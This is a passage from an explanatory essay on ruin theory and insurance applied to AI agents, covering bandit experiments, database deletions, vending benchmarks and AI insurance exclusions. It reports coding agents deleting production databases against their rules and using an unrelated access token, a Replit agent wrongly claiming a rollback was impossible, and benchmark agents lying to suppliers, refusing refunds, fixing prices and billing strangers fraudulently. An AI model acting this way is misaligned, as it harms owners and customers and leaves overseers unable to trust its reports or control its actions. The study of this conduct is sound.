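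The agent still has to use the budget to predict ruin. Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, ran agents for 500 rounds on eight arms with small average payoffs and a starting budget of 0.5. The ordinary algorithm survived in 19.5% of runs, and a version that explored less when its budget was low survived in only slightly more, 20.4%. Their method simulates 100 possible futures for each arm by drawing at random from the rewards that arm has already produced. It then picks an arm based partly on how often those futures end in ruin.

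With a penalty of 100 for ruin, this method survived in 73.6% of runs, and its average final budget was 1.84, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary algorithm. So caution increased the average budget up to a point. Raising the penalty to 1,000 increased survival by one percentage point but lowered the average budget to 1.74.

### When the owner pays for the agent's losses

An agent that keeps its own budget above zero may still be careless with its owner's money. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, trace the problem to the way an agent with a limited budget counts losses. If the agent has a budget $b$ and its next action brings a reward $R$, the value of its position is

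$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(-b, R)\bigr] + \sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b').$$

The first term reflects limited liability, so an agent with 10 units counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. The second term is what the agent expects to earn in later rounds, which it receives only if its budget stays positive. An agent with a small budget is cautious when many rounds remain, because the second term dominates, but takes risks when few remain and the first term dominates. Unlike Chen's agent, it may take these risks in a game that favors it.

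Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If it runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1 point. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which earns 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is best for the user on average, earning 7 points compared with 4.5 for the detailed one.

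With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant counts either bad outcome as a loss of 10. The moderate answer is now worth 8 to it and the detailed answer 9, so it chooses the detailed one. With many rounds left, it would first ask questions until satisfaction exceeded 20, so that a bad moderate answer could no longer end the conversation.

A coin game shows how far a player's interests can diverge from those of an owner who must cover the player's debts. The player starts with one dollar and has three rounds. In each round, the player chooses a silver coin, which always pays one dollar, or a gold coin, which wins or loses ten dollars with equal probability. Play stops if the money runs out. If the player can walk away from debts, the best first choice is gold, which leads to an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. The player's best plan leaves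 the owner with an expected $1.25 after covering the debts, while choosing silver every time would leave the owner with a certain $4.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and early 2025 on this game. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when encouraged to think at length. With ten rounds, where silver is the better start, all three chose silver. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both versions, and the reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when told to think as little as possible.

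This is weak evidence that the models adjust their risk-taking to the number of rounds, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. In the ten-round game, Gemini's written calculation counted the full ten-dollar loss, including the part the player could not pay. Counted that way, silver would also have been the better start over three rounds, so the model may have read the rules differently in the two games.

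The owner can't fix the problem with a bigger penalty if the penalty comes out of the agent's budget. Changing the assistant's worst outcome from −100 to −1,000 has no effect when the agent counts either one as −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the owner has to make a harmless alternative more attractive. In the one-round example, this means raising the reward for asking a question from 1 to more than 9. But this conclusion depends on the penalty coming out of the budget. Veroutis and Godin penalized their agents for ruin itself, on top of the lost budget, and this made them more careful.

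### Hiding the distance

All of these agents know their exact position. Chen's model leaves out partial observability, in which an agent has incomplete evidence about its position, but the favorable example is easy to extend to this case. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at 20 or 40 and cannot tell which. At 40 the risky action cannot cause immediate ruin, because a loss leaves the agent at 10, but at 20 it causes ruin 35% of the time. Given what the agent knows, its chance of immediate ruin is therefore 17.5%.

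The table gives the value of each action, assuming for simplicity that the agent learns its position immediately afterward.

| Position | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action | Chance of immediate ruin if risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 14 | 35% |
| 40 | 64 | 66 | 0% |
| 20 or 40, equally likely | 54 | 40 | 17.5% |

At 40 the risky action is better by only about two units, while at 20 it is worse by about 29. The agent should therefore gamble only if it is at least 94% sure that it is at 40. If it plays safe while uncertain, it does about one unit worse on average than an agent that can see its position. If it assumes it is at 40 and gambles, it does almost 15 units worse.

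The agent can also deal with its ignorance by building a reserve. After eleven safe steps it will be at either 31 or 51, and no single loss from either position can ruin it. It only needs to know a reliable minimum for its position. A coding agent could do something similar by making and testing a fresh copy of the data before deleting anything.

It can also be harmful for an agent to believe ruin is closer than it is, because it may take risks that its real position does not call for. In the losing game, an agent at 40 that believes it is at 10 will gamble, with a 60% chance of immediate catastrophe, even though it has two safe steps available.

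### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reports, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on code and actions.

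The agent said it had "panicked". When a language model is asked afterward to explain its behavior, its answer is poor evidence of the cause. The agent's statements about recovery are easier to check. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described rollback as reversing changes to the database as well as the code.

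Lemkin then tried the rollback. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin got the data back, but describes the recovery as manual. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, a recoverable loss could have become permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which real users depend on. The company began automatically separating development and production databases.

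A deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. The customer was PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from the live system. The agent found mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

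The agent's rules prohibited guessing, and they prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane had not asked for any deletion. The agent searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single delete command, which erased the production database in nine seconds.

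In its later explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. The guess was wrong, and the damage also depended on what the token permitted and how the volume was deleted. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to the whole account, the widest level available, and Railway concedes that its setup process did not make the choice of level obvious. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, where deletion took effect at once.

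The humans were also wrong about how much data remained. Crane believed that the deletion had also destroyed the volume's backups and that the newest surviving copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover anything more. But Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the delete command had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the database, apparently in full.

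Recovering the data did not undo all the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. A measure of ruin based only on whether the data survived would leave out this harm.

In both incidents the agent misjudged how close it was to ruin. The Cursor agent underestimated the danger before it acted, and the Replit agent overstated the loss afterward. The correct information was in Replit's guide and in Railway's token permissions and backup systems, not in the delete command, which looks the same whether or not another copy exists.

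Similar mistakes have ended worse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes how Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent deleted months of editing work on a finished season, which left the show unable to air.

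These cases limit what an agent can take from ruin theory. An agent should still keep a reserve, since a tested copy stored elsewhere protects the data whether or not the agent knows about it. But ruin theory also advises taking more risk when far from ruin and less when close, which is unsafe for an agent that has to guess the distance. Written instructions not to guess did not stop the agent at PocketOS from guessing.

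Railway responded by making deletions through its API also wait 48 hours before becoming final, and it now delays the deletion of backups by the same amount. In Chen's model this would be like moving the agent farther from zero, so that misjudging its position is less likely to ruin it. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time.

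## AI agents that stay solvent while harming others

A bank balance reflects only what the account holder gains and loses, so it can leave out harm to other people. Every formula in ruin theory depends on a single number of this kind. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, ranks the agents by their bank balances. It has also published what the agents did to suppliers, customers and rivals while earning the money.

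### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Simulated suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. An agent that fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt, and its run ends early. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs, and the agent is told that nothing else counts.

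Apart from the uncertain sales, this is close to the gambler's situation. The agent can check its balance at any time and knows when play ends. But it can't protect itself by doing nothing, because an agent that never bought or sold anything would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt eleven days later.

Early models often failed at this job because they got confused. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested the models of the time on a first version, which counted both cash and unsold stock toward net worth. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218. In its shortest run, it tried to stock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived, wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the game, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. None of the model's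 five runs ended with a net worth below $476, so the agent was nowhere near ruin, but it was wrong about where the ruin threshold lay.

Agents have since become much better at making money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and its cheaper GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. Astra's balance would cover the daily fee for 21 years. Both averages are still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

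### What the agents did for the money

In one September run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount the first supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

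Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

Some of the misconduct involves other agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Each is scored separately, but they can email and trade with one another, which lets them fix prices.

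| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct across both versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
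| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

The balances of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol differ by only 7% and don't indicate which model lied. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5, even though it stayed out of the cartels that Opus 5 joined.

### Whether the agents needed to cheat

In the July 2026 arena games, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Over six games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which reports Andon Labs' findings. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. If the two leaders owed their customers similar amounts, a rough estimate is that Opus 5 saved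 $108 a game by not paying. That is about 1.5% of its final balance, and it finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

So an agent could pay refunds and win. The comparison is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct, because GPT-5.6 Sol also misbehaved. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol also broke two truces, while Opus 5 broke eleven. Because the models differ in skill as well as honesty, a proper test would run the same model twice, once with a requirement to pay every valid refund.

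In other results, harmful conduct accompanied both strong and weak performance. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 led the benchmark in early 2026 while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only agent that initiated price collusion in its arena games, but it finished behind both rivals.

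The best evidence that honesty may reduce an agent's earnings comes from Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but did not lie as earlier Claude models had, and that it earned much less than Opus 4.7. Most of the reasons were unrelated to honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its vending machine nearly empty and charged too much. But Opus 4.7 also negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing price quotes may have helped.

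An agent can therefore reach the top of the ranking honestly and still gain from an extra lie. Opus 5.5 paid 26% less for sodas after a supplier matched the false $1.00 quote. Each refund an agent fails to pay also leaves its balance higher by that amount. GPT-6 Astra's record shows that a high score didn't require cheating, but an agent whose only goal is a higher balance has no reason to avoid cheating that would raise it further.

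### Objections to the simulation

No real supplier or customer lost anything in these tests, and Andon Labs accepted much of this objection in February 2026. But in a passage quoted by Claude World, a site about the Claude models, it asked whether newer training might encourage the same behavior outside a simulation. Developers used to train models mainly as helpful assistants, but they increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for achieving goals.

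The instructions also require profit. An agent that knows it will be judged only on its balance might reasonably treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed. Andon Labs says it made the scoring explicit so that agents would know exactly what to optimize. That is a good reason for clear rules, but it doesn't answer the objection. A better answer is that GPT-6 Astra worked toward the same goal and never lied. If the instructions do explain the other agents' conduct, owners who give an agent a balance as its only goal risk the same conduct.

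A harder objection is that the models may detect that they are in a test. Fable 5's reasoning justified skipping a payment on the grounds that the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs replies that the same model refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Fraud against a simulated insurer harms nobody either, so awareness of the simulation can't be the whole explanation. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect. The refusal shows that the model has limits, but not that it would treat real customers as it treated simulated ones.

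### Businesses with real money

Tests outside the simulation have produced both generosity and fraud. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), older Claude models ran a real shop in the company's offices, and staff talked them into selling goods at a loss. After Anthropic added a second agent as manager, discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the models behave like a friend who wants to be nice. These mistakes cost the shop money, so they showed up in its accounts.

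*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None of the seven businesses had any revenue. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided Qwen's invoices, so they did not affect its balance. If some of the strangers had paid, the fraud would have counted as income.

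Andon Labs published its own real-money test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each designed and started five businesses, including a same-day printing service for funeral programs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. The rules prohibited unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Each business also had to give customers something they couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

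All fifteen businesses lost money. The five run by GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and had the smallest average loss, $89. Claude's five made eleven sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's five made one sale and lost an average of $256. These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Andon Labs commented that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

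An agent that had spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen agents. The balance in this test rewards inactivity, whereas in Vending-Bench 2 the daily fee bankrupts an inactive agent. The balance also doesn't show whether an agent earns little because it is careful or because it is bad at business. Faisal notes that Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one. A false birth date costs nothing, so neither choice directly affected the score.

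Fifteen businesses over three days, before Christmas, are too few to rank the models with any confidence.

### When money can stand for a harm

Suppose a customer pays an AI agent $2.50 for a drink and the can is faulty. If the agent refunds the $2.50, the payment repairs the harm and the agent's balance reflects the loss. If the agent ignores the customer's email, it keeps the $2.50, and the customer bears a loss that does not appear in the agent's score.

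A fine can change the agent's decision. Let $g$ be what the agent gains from a harmful act, $q$ the chance that somebody makes it pay, and $F$ the amount it then has to pay. The expected change in its balance is

$$g - qF,$$

and an agent that maximizes its expected balance commits the act whenever this is positive. If one ignored email in ten leads to a $10 fine, ignoring it saves $2.50 and costs $1 on average, so the agent comes out $1.50 ahead. The fine would have to exceed $25 to make the refund the better choice. In the July arena games, $q$ was close to zero. Agents could report misconduct to the management, but TechRepublic relates that every report received the same automated reply and no action followed. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it carried no clear penalty.

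A large fine may deter an agent from harming a customer without making the agent's balance an accurate measure of the harm. For the balance to be accurate, the expected fine $qF$ (the probability of being fined times the amount) must equal the customer's loss. If the fine goes to a regulator, it lowers the agent's balance without compensating the customer.

Leaving harm out of the balance also distorts the calculation of ruin. Suppose a shop, like the gambler, starts with 10 units and has a 60% chance of gaining a unit each round and a 40% chance of losing one. Its chance of ruin is 1.7%. Now suppose a quarter of its losses are refunds it could refuse. If it refuses them all, it still gains a unit in 60% of rounds, but it loses one in only 30% and breaks even in the rest. The ratio $\rho$ in the ruin formula, the chance of a loss divided by the chance of a win, falls from two-thirds to one-half.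 This reduces the chance of ruin to $(1/2)^{10}$, or 0.1%, while average earnings rise from 0.2 to 0.3 units per round.

By the standards of ruin theory, the shop that cheats its customers is both safer and more profitable. An insurer that refused valid claims would also look safer, because it would pay out less. An agent that tries only to avoid its own ruin therefore has a motive to pass its losses to others, and the motive is strongest when its balance is low. Charging the shop for every refund it refused would bring its chance of ruin back to 1.7%.

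But someone must first identify the harm. Refunds are the easy case, because the customer knows that the can was faulty, what it cost and whom to ask. A supplier that lowers its price to match an invented quote doesn't know it has lost anything. A cartel's customers likewise can't tell from a high price that sellers fixed it. In one arena game, Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with its rivals and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. To include such harms in the balance, people have to decide what counts as a lie or a cartel, search the agents' messages for examples and set an amount for each one.

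The list matters because some agents adjust their behavior to what is on it. Before joining the cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it, noted that the rules did not single out price coordination, and went ahead. In another case it declined to collude because this was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that when the model held back, it seemed to do so from fear of the consequences and not on ethical grounds. An agent like this has no reason to avoid a harm that is missing from the list. Designers can set a separate limit on each kind of harm instead of converting everything into dollars, but they still have to list the kinds.

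An agent's account balance doesn't reflect some harms even when everyone can see them. The agent can pay $2.50 to replace a faulty can, but no payment brings back a person killed by a contaminated one. A charge also can't take more than the account contains, so someone else bears any loss beyond that amount.

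## Insurers, ruin thresholds and AI risks

When an AI agent does more harm than its owner can pay for, an insurer could pay the difference. Lundberg developed his version of ruin theory for insurers, so it should fit them best. Even in their case, lawmakers choose the level of wealth at which an insurer must close, and actuaries estimate the odds of ruin from records of past losses. Those records are already good for driverless cars but barely exist for general-purpose AI, and many insurers have therefore excluded it from their policies.

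### A ruin threshold set by law

In Lundberg's model, ruin occurs when an insurer's surplus falls below zero. The EU makes insurers stop before that point. Its Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, set two levels of capital (roughly what an insurer owns minus what it expects to owe).

The legal text in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, defines the higher capital requirement. An insurer must hold enough capital to absorb a year's losses from all quantifiable risks with 99.5% probability, so losses should exceed its capital in only one year out of 200. The 99.5% standard is a policy choice. If an insurer faced a 0.5% risk every year, there would be a 14% chance that its losses would exceed its capital at least once in 30 years. A 99.9% standard would reduce this to 3%, but insurers would need more capital and would probably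 charge customers for it.

The lower level is the minimum capital requirement. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), it corresponds to 85% confidence over a year and normally lies between 25% and 45% of the higher level. For example, an insurer's two levels might be €100 million and €35 million. If its capital falls below €100 million, it must tell its supervisor at once, submit a recovery plan within two months and normally restore the capital within six. If its capital falls below €35 million, it has one month to present a rescue plan and three months to get back above the minimum. If it does not recover in time, the supervisor withdraws its license.

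A higher threshold makes ruin more likely but less harmful. In the earlier example of Lundberg's formula, an insurer with a reserve of twenty average claims had a 1.5% chance of ever running out of money. If the law requires it to close when the reserve falls to ten, the chance of closure is 11%. The shareholders are worse off, but the insurer closes with ten average claims' worth of money left for customers, unless one huge claim has taken the reserve below that.

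To calculate the higher requirement, an insurer first works out the capital $C_i$ that it would need for each main category of risk alone, such as falling investments or unexpectedly large claims. The directive then combines them:

$$C = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_{ij}\,C_i\,C_j},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the assumed correlation between two risks. For two risks of €100 million with a correlation of 0.25, this gives

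$$\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2 + 2\times 0.25\times 100\times 100} = \sqrt{25{,}000} \approx 158.$$

The insurer needs €158 million instead of €200 million because the two risks seldom go badly wrong in the same year.

The formula leaves out harm that nobody has insured, and every number that enters it must already be in euros. This is easy for a flooded house, but for a death or a leaked medical record, the insurer enters what it expects to pay under its contracts and court rulings, which may be far less than the harm.

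### What happens when an insurer fails

Unlike a gambler who runs out of money and has to stop playing, a failed insurer still has policyholders, some of whom will make claims for years. Clifford Chance's *The New EU Insurance Recovery and Resolution Directive* (2025) describes rules that EU countries must apply from January 2027. Authorities will be able to sell a failing insurer's business, move it to a temporary "bridge" company, separate out some of its assets, or make investors and creditors absorb losses. They can also choose a solvent run-off, in which the insurer stops selling policies and pays existing claims as they come due. The industry will fund the financing arrangements.

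The legal publisher Chambers points out that a run-off is often better than the weekend rescues used for banks. Policyholders' direct claims also have priority over most other debts in an ordinary insolvency. Authorities will prepare some of this in advance. *Recovery and Resolution*, a page from the Austrian supervisor FMA, states that resolution plans should cover at least 40% of the market.

An insurer's failure may be final for its shareholders but not for its customers, because another company can take over its promises to pay. The customers may hardly notice the change.

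### Driverless cars and the record of claims

Motor insurers count miles and claims to estimate how often drivers crash, and they can do the same for driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage and crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
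|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that operators must file with the federal road safety agency. The human figures come from police records in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

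The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get little snow. It also can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the US average of slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo has an interest in the results, but it publishes the data and has put the method through peer review.

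Insurers care more about claims than crashes because claims cost them money. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) reports that the human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than that baseline. They had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

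These percentages are based on only nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims against Waymo, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because two claims is such a small sample, the true reduction could be as low as about 70%. Even that would be a large improvement, and an insurer could use it to set a price.

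Jang's paper addresses a harder question, which is how far an insurer should trust the record from a single city. Actuaries use a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{the city's own rate} + (1-Z)\times\text{the average rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w+K}.$$

Here $w$ measures how much experience the city has provided. The constant $K$ is large when claims vary a lot by chance and small when cities really differ. The weight $Z$ has the same form as the weight a Kelly bettor should give their own forecast relative to the market's. Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate came from outside its own record.

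A population of human drivers changes slowly, but each new software release can change how every car in a self-driving fleet drives. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. An insurer that uses the combined record to price coverage for the next release assumes that the new software will drive about as well as the old.

### Why insurers exclude generative AI

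Car insurers can measure exposure to risk in miles driven, but general-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent. A language model may draft an advertisement in one minute and control a company's database in the next, so the number of words it produces is a poor measure of the danger. Insurers also have few past AI losses to study.

Until recently, many business policies covered AI by default because they didn't mention it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for the US market, published forms that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from January 2026. Their definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property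 damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to harm from a business's products and finished work.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use ISO's exclusion forms or their own versions. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and pension plan management. It applies to almost any use of AI, and even to failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

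Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to building contractors, counted 4,078 state filing records for such exclusions up to July 31, 2026. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of these were in force. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, was describing the exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies.

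Lam explains in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that AI creates risks nobody considered when insurers set their premiums, and that an insurer that can't exclude them may refuse to insure the business at all. The lawsuits so far don't help much with pricing. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that the number of AI-related suits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025 and more than doubled in 2025 alone. An average of past years would badly underestimate the next year's total. About a third of the cases are patent, copyright and privacy disputes, which are little help in estimating how often AI will injure someone.

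Under these exclusions, if a contractor uses AI for one cost estimate and the building later fails, the insurer may refuse the whole claim because part of it arose from AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, notes that no leading court case has yet shown how judges will read the exclusions.

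The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling AI policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's first policy paid only if an AI system performed worse than the insurer had expected when assessing it. Under such a policy, a chatbot expected to be right 95% of the time could give a disastrous answer without triggering a payment, as long as it was still right 95% of the time.

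For most businesses, though, insurers are excluding AI risks faster than they are offering replacement cover. The law firm Fenwick compares this to cyber insurance, where insurers at first covered hacking by default and later introduced exclusions, explicit cover and separate policies. Businesses could already buy separate cyber cover when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors from insurers whose forms state regulators review. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. McMullin thinks some insurers may choose to cover AI risk, probably for an extra premium, but expects most types of policy to exclude it in some form.

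### One model behind many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A fire in Lyon doesn't make a fire in Hamburg more likely, so an insurer that covers many houses can predict its total claims well. If thousands of businesses use the same language model, a single fault or security hole can harm all of them in the same week.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because its AI fails. The average yearly cost is $10 million whether the failures happen separately or together. The table compares three cases. In the mixed case, each business has a 0.6% chance of a failure of its own, and there is a 0.4% chance that a shared fault hits all of them.

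| How the failures arise | Average yearly cost | Capacity needed for 99.5% of years | Cost in the worst case listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $13 million | $13 million in a one-in-200 year |
| Always from a shared fault | $10 million | $1 billion | $1 billion in a one-in-100 year |
| Mixed | $10 million | $9 million | $1 billion in a one-in-250 year |

The 99.5% rule has a weakness in the mixed case, because the shared fault is so rare that it falls within the 0.5% of outcomes the rule excludes. The insurer therefore needs less money to meet the standard than if all failures were independent, even though it could lose $1 billion in a single year. Supervisors can demand extra capital for such a risk only if they suspect it exists.

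More customers also help less when losses are correlated. Under the Solvency II formula, an insurer with 100 uncorrelated risks of €100 million each needs €1 billion of capital, or €10 million per risk. If the correlation between the risks is 0.25, it needs about €5.1 billion, or €51 million per risk, and adding customers cannot bring this below €50 million per risk.

Driverless taxis share software, so a bad update could affect a whole fleet. But each crash harms a few people, and the operator can take the cars off the road when the first reports come in. A general-purpose model may be in use at thousands of companies that don't know they share a weakness. Its developer may also be unable to withdraw it if customers have downloaded their own copies.

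### Harm beyond a company's capital

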